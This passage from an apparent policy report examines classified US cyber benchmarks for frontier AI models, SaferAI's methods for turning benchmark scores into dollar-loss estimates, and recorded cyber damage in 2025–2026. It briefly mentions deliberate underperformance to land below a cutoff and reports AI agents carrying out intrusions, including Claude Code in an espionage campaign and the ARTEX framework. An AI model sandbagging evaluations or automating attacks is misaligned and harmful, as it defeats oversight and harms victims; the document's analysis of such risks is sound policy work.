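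The exemption has a practical justification, since open models did not yet match the best American models and many come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But a developer can't withdraw an open model after release, so if one did cross the cutoff, defenders would need the head start even more. Models below the cutoff aren't covered anyway, so the exemption affects only open models above it, which the framework was designed to cover.

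The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government has tested them, Mint reported, citing Politico. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to some US organisations. The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

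Testing in sequence could give American agencies time to fix flaws before more people have access to the model, but it delays a second opinion from the UK institute. The institute publishes results from its simulated network attacks, which outsiders can compare with a developer's claims. If it receives a model only after release, those results arrive too late to influence the release decision.

### What secrecy protects

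A secret test is harder to train for, because developers can't include its problems in a model's training data and the model can't recall unpublished solutions. This is an advantage in cybersecurity, where models have quickly saturated public tests and sometimes answered from memory.

Classifying the benchmark also hides what the government can detect. Hickok (2026) mainly criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which exploits the government would miss. A commentary in Semafor adds that learning a model's abilities early may help the government's own offensive and defensive cyber operations, which it would want to keep private anyway.

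These arguments support keeping the test problems secret, but they give less reason to keep the cutoff secret. Knowing that a model must solve 60% of the problems doesn't help a developer prepare for problems it has never seen. It could help a developer make a model underperform on purpose, but the developer would need some idea of the model's score to land just below the cutoff. Publishing "60%" would tell outsiders very little, though, without a description of what a model at that level can do, such as breaking into a typical company network without human help.

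A secret test can still saturate, and only people with access to the scores will notice. A classified process also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't tell whether the cutoff separates models that cause harm from models that don't. For a first comparison, they would need a list of covered models but not the test problems. Suppose the NSA assessed 20 models and designated ten, and investigators later linked the 20 models to 12 serious break-ins. The cutoff would look useful if 11 of the break-ins involved covered models, but it would seem to separate the models poorly if only six did. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many people used each model and whether the covered ones had stronger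 safeguards.

Publishing such a government list seems to add little risk of pointing criminals to the most capable models, at least once those models are public, because companies already advertise their models' abilities. OpenAI, for example, announced that Astra had reached its highest cyber tier.

A developer that disagrees with a designation has little information with which to contest it. The score may depend on the computing budget, the tools or one badly designed problem, and the order doesn't entitle the developer to see any of these. De Mooy proposes giving developers a written explanation, redacted only narrowly for national security, a way to get any restriction lifted, and an appeal to another authority.

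The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's double role in setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. It proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres' staff already work in secure facilities, and the centres' contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

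This would help catch technical mistakes without releasing the test. It would be less effective against political pressure, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An appeal to a body outside the department would handle that problem better.

Congress can examine classified programmes in closed sessions, but the order doesn't require the administration to tell it anything about the benchmark. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Without such checks, favouritism would be hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. De Mooy says about 100 organisations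 had access through the informal process, with no published criteria for choosing them.

Semafor's commentary compares the framework with drug approval and car safety, where secret tests would not inspire confidence. According to the commentary, though, there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If that is right, the government would lose little by publishing the general method. Publication would also discourage companies from presenting a completed review as proof of safety.

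### A public trigger with classified tests

De Mooy proposes a compromise in which developers could use a public threshold to see which models need a review, while the tests in the review would stay classified. She also proposes publishing the kinds of capability that lead to designation and the standard of evidence the NSA director applies.

A public trigger for classified testing has to be broad enough to flag some harmless models, because the classified tests can clear those models later but can't identify a dangerous model that was never sent for testing. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, and ten of them have dangerous hacking skills.

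| Public trigger | Dangerous models sent for review | Other models sent for review | Total reviews | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 10 | 4 of 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Loose | 10 of 10 | 20 of 30 | 30 | 0 |

If every review took the full 30 days, an average of about one model would be under review at any time with the strict trigger, and about two and a half with the loose one. The NSA could probably manage that, but developers of 20 harmless models could face delays. A quick preliminary test could shorten most of those reviews.

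Choosing the trigger is harder. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. Of the measures discussed so far, only training compute allows this, but she criticises it because developers can stay below a threshold or add new abilities with little further compute. A public cyber benchmark would measure the danger more directly, but the scores would arrive too late and the test could soon saturate. A description in words would last longer, but people could disagree about whether a model fits it, as they did over OpenAI's Critical tier.

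De Mooy proposes treating any trigger as an administrative screen and adding other checks, including tests for dangerous capabilities, attention to changes after training, incident reports and a way to update the criteria. A workable version would be a compute screen with a power to call in smaller models for review. Large developers would know in advance that they faced review, though small ones would be less certain.

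The compromise would solve only part of the secrecy problem. Developers and Congress could debate the public trigger, but the cutoff inside the classified review would still determine which models are covered. De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews. These figures would reveal long delays or a benchmark that every model passes, but outsiders would still need the names of covered models to compare the cutoff with actual harm.

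### Export controls as a precedent

De Mooy bases her proposal partly on export controls. For decades, US rules have used published limits on encryption key length and computer performance to determine which products need review, while the government's methods of assessing those products have stayed classified. The Congressional Research Service also compares covered models to sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Countries coordinate export controls on these technologies through the Wassenaar Arrangement.

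Key length is a good measure for this purpose because it is closely related to what the government wants to control. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An eavesdropper who can try a billion keys a second needs at most about 18 minutes to find a 40-bit key, but up to 2.3 years to find a 56-bit one. The exporter and the regulator can both calculate these times before the product goes on sale.

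Such a limit becomes outdated at a predictable rate as computers improve. If computers double in speed every two years, a key needs one more bit in that time to take equally long to break. A limit on computer performance would have to double every two years to keep covering only the same top share of machines. Left unchanged for ten years, it would be 32 times too low and might cover ordinary office computers.

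A score on a cyber benchmark has no comparable unit, because solving 60% of a set of hacking problems does not correspond to a known amount of time, money or damage. Progress is also faster and less regular. The UK institute earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. Even at that rate, a limit based on task length would have to rise eightfold in two years to keep covering only the leading models. Raising it would also exempt models that had not become any less dangerous, as happens with compute cutoffs.

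The export-control precedent supports publishing a compute screen more than it supports publishing a cyber score, because a company can calculate compute itself, as it can key length. Export controls do show that a government can publish the rule for who must submit a product without publishing everything its experts know about the product.

### The federal definition of "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official communications. The president's science and technology adviser had until 28 November to send him proposed legislation defining the term.

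The White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public. In late November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, but neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

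For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law and covers the same technologies and systems (Mondaq, *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*). The interim definition therefore sets no new capability cutoff, although the name suggests one, and a system can count as "super intelligence" without being a covered frontier model.

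The proposal must address whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, which only Congress can change. If Congress replaced the current definition with one limited to highly capable systems, laws that rely on the term might no longer apply to weaker ones, including those that cause harm through widespread use rather than exceptional ability. A separate definition for frontier models would avoid this problem.

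## Estimating financial losses from a cyber benchmark score

A score on a hacking benchmark has no obvious meaning in time or money, unlike the length of an encryption key. SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the 12 company frameworks, has tried to convert such scores into expected losses in dollars. Experts supply the link between score and harm, as in the epidemic forecast for the Virology Capabilities Test, but SaferAI breaks the path to harm into steps and asks for an estimate of each one.

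### A pilot with one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attack on an S&P 500 company. Criminals send targeted emails to gain access, install malicious software, spread through the network, and steal data or money or demand a ransom. The pilot study covered only the chance that the criminals succeed in developing and deploying the software. In another study, professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% for criminals without help from a language model.

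The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles in areas such as cryptography and web security. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. SaferAI picked five puzzles with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest their model could solve.

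The experts met online for two hours and had about 15 minutes per puzzle. SaferAI had invited 20 people, and 11 accepted. Two could not attend, two left after the first hour and two misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets of usable answers.

The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they estimated 40% to 65%. SaferAI had divided the experts into two groups, and much of the uncertainty came from a disagreement between them. One group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team 42 minutes,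 final estimates ran from 35% to 45% in the first group and from 27% to 28% in the second.

Agreement within a group is weak evidence that the group is right, because members saw each other's answers before giving their final ones. One expert cut an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which may have been a sensible correction or a response to social pressure. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, so some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new one.

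Murray and colleagues concluded that writing more capture-the-flag puzzles would not help, because the experts already knew what the model could solve but disagreed about what this meant for real attacks. Uplift studies would reduce how much the experts had to guess.

### From one step to a yearly loss

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general procedure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, with co-authors from organisations including Cisco, RAND and Irregular. It works as follows:

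1. Choose a scenario by combining an attacker, a target and a method. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Split the scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The probability is the product of several steps, which SaferAI took from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.
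3. Estimate each of these values for a world without useful AI, using past attacks, industry and police data, and a specialist's review.
4. Show experts benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, ask what the value would be if this were the hardest task the attackers' model could solve more than nine times in ten. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
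5. Combine the answers by random sampling. A computer picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies them to get a yearly loss. Many repetitions produce a range of losses.

With N attackers, A attempts each per year, a probability of success P and damage D per success, the yearly loss is

N × A × P × D.

SaferAI considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI to mark the answers. It kept Cybench and added BountyBench, which contains 40 software flaws from bug bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. A model has to detect, exploit or repair each flaw in real code. SaferAI used BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting software and Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or using tools creatively.

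The method needs tasks ranked by difficulty, but BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty. SaferAI therefore had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check a sample.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals break into small firms, lock their files and demand payment. Every figure in this table is invented.

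| | No useful AI | Model solves half the tasks | Model solves all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
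| Yearly loss, best guess | $20 million | $45 million | $225 million |
| Yearly loss, 90% range | $9–45 million | $11–180 million | $25 million–$2 billion |

Without AI, 100 groups make a total of 2,000 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so 100 succeed and cause $20 million in losses. With a model that solves every task, no single row rises by more than a factor of 2.5, but losses are more than 11 times as large because the increases multiply together.

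SaferAI uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, to find which factor contributes most to the increase in loss. The chance of breaking in rises 2.5-fold and the total loss rises 11.25-fold, so the higher chance of breaking in accounts for ln 2.5/ln 11.25, or 38%, of the increase. The number of attempts accounts for 29%. If defenders brought the chance of breaking in back down to 20%, the loss would fall from $225 million to $90 million.

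The ranges in the last row come from a shortcut used instead of random sampling. It assumes that the number of groups, the attempts, the overall chance of success and the damage each have a 90% range from the best guess divided by k to the best guess multiplied by k. If the four errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the range for the loss runs from the best guess divided by k² to the best guess multiplied by k². The table uses a k of 1.5 without AI, 2 for the half score and 3 for the full score, since experts know least about models that do not yet exist.

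At the full score, the top of the range is 81 times the bottom, and the lower end overlaps with the range for no AI. The average loss, about $549 million, is much higher than the best guess because a few very large outcomes raise it.

If the errors were all in the same direction, as they might be for an expert who is pessimistic about everything, the range for a full score would be about $3 million to $18 billion. SaferAI draws all the values in a run from the same expert so that the result reflects this kind of consistent pessimism or optimism.

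### What the nine scenarios show

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. It asked each to estimate ten values at five levels of difficulty, discuss the answers, and then estimate the values again. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used only a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

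SaferAI compared two levels of AI capability with a world without useful AI. The lower level represents the best scores available in 2025, which were 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for an OpenAI coding agent running o3. The higher level represents a model that can solve all the tasks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss at the lower level was above the baseline. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. Losses rose again at the higher level. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, and no single factor explained the increase across all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most to the increase, partly because the simulated experts thought that attacking more often would raise the risk of being caught.

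The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of 2025 would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The language model often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and narrowing a lopsided range lowers its average. In the worked example, reducing k from 2 to 1.5 without changing any best guess would cut the average loss by about 21%, so AI would appear to have made the attacks less harmful.

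SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions but thinks they can help people compare risks and set priorities. These comparisons also need care, since a scenario could look less dangerous than another only because its baseline is very lopsided.

### How people and language models differed

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may partly be because probabilities can't exceed 100%, while these quantities have no such limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder.

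Experts also varied in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. For each expert, SaferAI measured the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the other estimates, and got values from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same value at every level of difficulty.

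The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the method multiplies the factors together. If the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 54% lower, the total loss would be about a tenth as large. For the ransomware scenario, some of the human estimates of the increase in risk were more than ten times the simulated ones.

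The language model also made a logical error by sometimes predicting that a more capable model would help attackers less than a weaker one, even though SaferAI had told it that a model able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have focused on how relevant each task was to the attack, or that SaferAI's ranking of the tasks was wrong.

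SaferAI acknowledges that the simulated experts' estimates may all be too low. The human experts' estimates could equally be too high, since nobody knows the right answer. In this comparison, changing which group of experts is used can change the estimated loss tenfold while the benchmark score stays the same.

### Objections and replies

The method depends on judgement wherever it connects a score to harm. SaferAI defends this on the grounds that the nuclear industry also uses expert estimates where data are scarce, and that publishing the numbers lets critics identify the exact value they dispute. Uplift studies would be better evidence, but they can't cover a state's most advanced espionage or a model that doesn't exist yet.

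SaferAI tested whether an expert reviewer would catch mistakes in the baseline figures, which describe a world without AI. It sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. That is a good sign for the baseline figures, although only one reviewer was tested. It is little evidence about the estimates with AI, because reviewers have no record of past attacks to check those against.

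Some steps also have little to do with either benchmark. The largest increase at 2025 levels was for phishing, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, or deceiving people. The simulated experts attributed the increase to models already being able to write personalised emails and gather information about their targets. A model could get much better at these tasks without scoring higher on either benchmark, and the estimated loss would not change. Murray and colleagues recognise this gap and hope to fill it with other tests.

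SaferAI's loss estimates stop at a benchmark's hardest task, so it chose benchmarks that 2025 models were far from completing. But models can saturate cyber tests within months, as they did with OpenAI's. Once models can solve every Cybench puzzle, the method gives the same estimated loss for a model that barely solves the last one and for a model that can do far more. The full-score estimate is then at best a minimum, and experts have to make new estimates using a harder benchmark.

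The scenarios also hold defences fixed while attackers improve. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and says the model could include better defences later. Attackers also change their methods, so a scenario based on last year's attacks may describe a type of attack that has become less common. For example, the ransomware group Clop used to both steal and lock victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them.

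SaferAI assumes that every attacker has full access to a model's dangerous abilities, because determined users can still get around safeguards. It suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets this access. If 40% of the criminals in the worked example had it, the loss at the full score would be roughly $20 million plus 40% of the extra $205 million, or $102 million.

Other simplifications lower the estimates. The model assumes a fixed number of attackers even when attacks become more likely to succeed, although higher profits would probably attract more criminals. Experts also estimate average damage, and may give too little weight to rare attacks that do enormous harm. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling such attacks separately.

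The most serious weakness is the lack of outcome data to check the estimates against. Attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks, so even the baseline is uncertain. SaferAI says the estimates should be reviewed if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistent yearly records show no change. One of its ransomware scenarios predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI models saturate BountyBench, an increase security firms should notice.

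A test of this kind is worthwhile, but its result could be ambiguous because models, defences and criminal methods all change at the same time, and records of losses seldom show whether the attackers used AI. SaferAI would also like to register predictions before uplift studies begin. This would test the middle of the chain more cleanly, because researchers control who gets the model, but it wouldn't test the estimates of how many criminals will attack or how much they will steal.

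### Working back from a tolerable loss

SaferAI starts with a benchmark score and estimates the financial loss. Koessler and colleagues propose starting with an acceptable level of risk and using it to set a capability cutoff. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

SaferAI describes how a regulator could use its scenarios to set limits on losses. The regulator would first work out what share of the overall risk a scenario represents, then give it the same share of the total limit. For example, if the regulator accepts $2.4 billion a year in losses from all comparable cybercrime, and the ransomware attacks in the worked example make up 5% of that risk, the limit for this scenario is $120 million a year.

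The best guess of the loss is $45 million for a model that solves half the tasks and $225 million for one that solves them all. The cutoff, where the loss reaches $120 million, is a score of about 80% if the loss grows by a constant percentage with each additional point, or about 71% if it grows by a constant number of dollars. Experts who estimate losses at only a few levels of difficulty can't show which curve is right.

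The choice of estimate matters even more. The cutoffs below all use the same invented figures and limit, and they assume constant percentage growth between the three columns of the earlier table.

| Which estimate of the loss must stay below $120 million | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| Top of the 90% range | 35% |
| Average | 65% |
| Best guess | 80% |
| Bottom of the 90% range | None, even at a full score |

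The same calculation can show how well safeguards must work. Using the best guesses, a model with a full score adds $205 million to the baseline loss, while the limit allows an extra $100 million. Before release, the model would therefore need safeguards that prevent at least 51% of the added loss. A rule that only requires safeguards above a score of 80% doesn't specify how effective they must be, so a company could comply with safeguards that barely work.

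Deciding on the limit first makes the decision harder to manipulate, provided the company or regulator also decides in advance which estimate to use. Otherwise, a company whose model scored 75% could choose the best guess and release the model without safeguards, even though the average would have required them. Deciding on the limit first does not make the cutoff more accurate, because both approaches depend on the same uncertain link between score and loss. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable for a strict rule, and would use them to inform the capability cutoff but not to determine it. That caution seems right, given that the estimates produce cutoffs ranging from 35% to none at all.

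## Cyber damage recorded in 2025 and 2026

SaferAI could not check its loss estimates against outcomes, but the public record now allows a rough comparison. In late 2025, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, which means it nearly triples in a year. No official data series on cyber damage has grown that fast. There is no reason to expect damage to rise in proportion to a benchmark score, but a capability tier based on that score is hard to justify if the score and damage are unrelated.

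### Fraud losses reported to the FBI

People reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses had grown by 49% in 2022, 21% in 2023 and 33% in 2024, so the increase in 2025 was not unusual.

The report links $893 million of the 2025 losses, about 4%, to AI. Without those losses, the total would still have risen by about 20%. About 71% of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. The five crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and phone number hijacking) made up 0.7% of AI-linked losses. Sixteen complaints linked ransomware to AI, and none reported a loss.

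Most of the recorded AI-linked damage therefore came from deceiving people, which tests of hacking skill do not measure. But the AI label depends on what victims notice and report. The FBI suspects that many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved. If AI played a part in half of the $8.6 billion lost to these scams, those losses alone would be nearly five times the recorded total for all AI-linked crime. The label can also exaggerate AI's effect, because a scammer who used a chatbot might have succeeded without one.

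### More ransomware victims, about the same money

The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025. That figure normally excludes lost business, wages and recovery costs, and some victims report no loss. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) puts the economic damage from a single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at more than $2.5 billion, over 75 times the FBI's total.

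Data on ransom payments are better because criminals usually collect them in cryptocurrency, which outsiders can trace without the victim's help. Chainalysis, a company that traces these payments, counted $820 million for 2025. Its first count for 2024 was $813 million, which it later raised to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. Payments rose by about 1% whether we compare the first counts or the revised 2024 count with the expected 2025 figure, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%.

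Victims became much less willing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates as about 64% in 2024 and 29% in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the number of paying victims fell by about a third:

1.5 × 29/64 ≈ 0.68.

To keep revenue level, gangs would have needed to raise the average payment by nearly half. Gangs can pad their lists of victims, which would make attacks appear to rise and the payment rate appear to fall. But the payment rate also fell among clients of Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, reaching a record low in the second quarter of 2026 (*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026).

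The size of payments in Coveware's cases varies too much to show a trend. The average rose 176% in that quarter, to $1.9 million, then fell 45% in the next, while the median moved in the opposite direction both times. A few large payments by law firms caused much of the rise. The gang responsible, Silent Ransom, relied on phone calls from fake IT staff, and some of its members walked into offices and persuaded employees to let them use a computer. A model could help write the script for such a call, but a score on a network simulation would not predict the result.

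### Exploited software flaws

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is closer to what cyber benchmarks measure. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). It found another 495 in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than in the previous six months. Newly published flaws grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

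The median time from a flaw's publication to recorded exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers seem to have become faster, but part of the drop could come from the sharp rise in published flaws, which makes a larger share of known flaws recent. Exploited flaws would then tend to be newer even if attackers worked at the same speed. Two other figures support this explanation. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, and the share exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

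Other companies' figures show a sharper change, but it came before the strongest models. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the security company Mandiant's estimate that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a fix was available. In 2018 it began 63 days after a fix, according to *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security), so AI may have had nothing to do with much of this decline. Kutscher, a Mandiant executive, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

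VulnCheck also tracked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same proportion as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not support the stronger warnings about AI-assisted discovery. His figures are good evidence that flaws found with AI are not unusually dangerous once published, but much weaker evidence about attackers' use of AI. Criminals who find flaws with a model don't record that in a public database, and those who use a model to exploit older flaws wouldn't appear in the count.

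### Before and after Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the UK institute's simulated network attack. Few of the available data series allow a clean comparison of cyber damage before and after that announcement.

| Measure | Before April 2026 | Including or after April 2026 | Recorded link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion in 2024, $20.9 billion in 2025 | No annual total yet | About 4% of 2025 losses |
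| Ransom payments, first count | $813 million for 2024, $820 million for 2025 | No annual total yet | None |
| Ransomware victims claimed per month | 573 in 2025 | 794 in July–September, 852 in October | None |
| Newly exploited flaws | 884 in 2025 | 495 in January–June | 14 exploited flaws that researchers found with AI |
| Median days from publication to exploitation | 120 in 2025 | 80 in January–June | None |

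The half-year figures combine three months before Mythos Preview with three months after it, so only the ransomware counts extend far enough to show a change. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) reports these counts from the security company ZeroFox. The busiest quarter of 2025 had 2,091 claims, or 697 a month. ZeroFox's totals imply about 660 a month in the first half of 2026, before the monthly count rose to 794 and then 852. Most of the acceleration therefore came after April.

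Other causes could explain the rise, though the timing is suggestive. Nord Security, which also found a record quarter, attributes the rise to gangs recovering from police action that had held activity down in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026)). It also points to the shift from locking files to stealing data and threatening to publish it, which lets a gang attack more victims with less effort. A rivalry between the two largest gangs may have contributed, after one began offering its partners 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70% to 80%. Gangs still get into victims' networks in broadly the same ways.

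The number of active ransomware gangs rose from 91 to 117 in the third quarter, and groups outside the top ten claimed most of the victims for the first time, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). We would expect more small gangs if AI made ransomware attacks easier for beginners, but also if police had broken up the large gangs and their members had started new ones.

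The counts are also uncertain. For the same quarter, ZeroFox recorded at least 2,381 victims, Check Point 2,830 and Nord Security 2,894. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627, a count from the research site Comparitech. The highest count is 22% above the lowest, a larger gap than the 14% by which ZeroFox's total exceeded its previous record. All four counts depend heavily on the gangs' own claims, and one gang seems to have published a batch of older cases in July as though they were new.

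### An espionage campaign and a free hacking tool

Investigators can sometimes observe AI's role in a single attack even when aggregate figures don't show it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation.

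Security researchers criticised the account because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Other defenders could have used these to look for the same intruders and to check the account. Some also doubted the estimate of how much of the work AI did. Even if that estimate is right, it does not measure how difficult AI's part was, since people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

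At the time of the campaign, Anthropic's policy set no threshold for cyber operations and listed them as a subject for further study. Its strongest public model, Claude Opus 4.1, had ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic had adopted these because of biological and similar weapons. Anthropic detected the campaign by monitoring how customers used its models, and then banned the accounts.

Evidence of AI use in ordinary attacks was stronger by late 2026. ARTEX is a free tool that connects a language model to hacking software and lets several AI agents carry out an intrusion. Its Chinese developer published it in summer 2026 for authorised security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access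 in under three hours, according to the FBI notice reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

The clearest recorded damage is the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, reported in an FBI notice on the AI-driven pentesting framework ARTEX. For a second campaign, the notice reports only attempted sign-ins to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, although Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes the campaign as enabling access to them. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) also points out that the sign-ins were only attempts, and adds that Amazon, which recorded ARTEX agents attacking its decoy systems, could not verify the agents' reported successes against other targets.

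The security company CrowdStrike says a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). That would be about 13 a day, and the total would far exceed the few successful breaches in the campaign that Anthropic described. The figures come from different investigators, who may count breaches differently, but they fit the view that automation increases the scale of attacks.

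ARTEX also shows how easily people can blame AI for unrelated trouble. The FBI's warning coincided with outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation regulator, but officials did not link any of the outages to the tool (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*).

### What members of crime forums did with AI

Ben Collier, a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, presented a study of online crime forums covering the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* summarises his talk. Sellers on the forums advertised "dark AI" products, which they described as language models built or altered for crime. The products attracted some early enthusiasm but had little impact.

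Many aspiring criminals also tried ordinary tools such as ChatGPT and Claude and excitedly reported what they found. Most lacked the basic technical skills to use the tools effectively for crime. The tools were more useful for the routine work behind a criminal business, which Collier compares to the administration and engineering of a small start-up. Criminals often don't need to get around a model's safeguards to get help with this work, because the requests look harmless.

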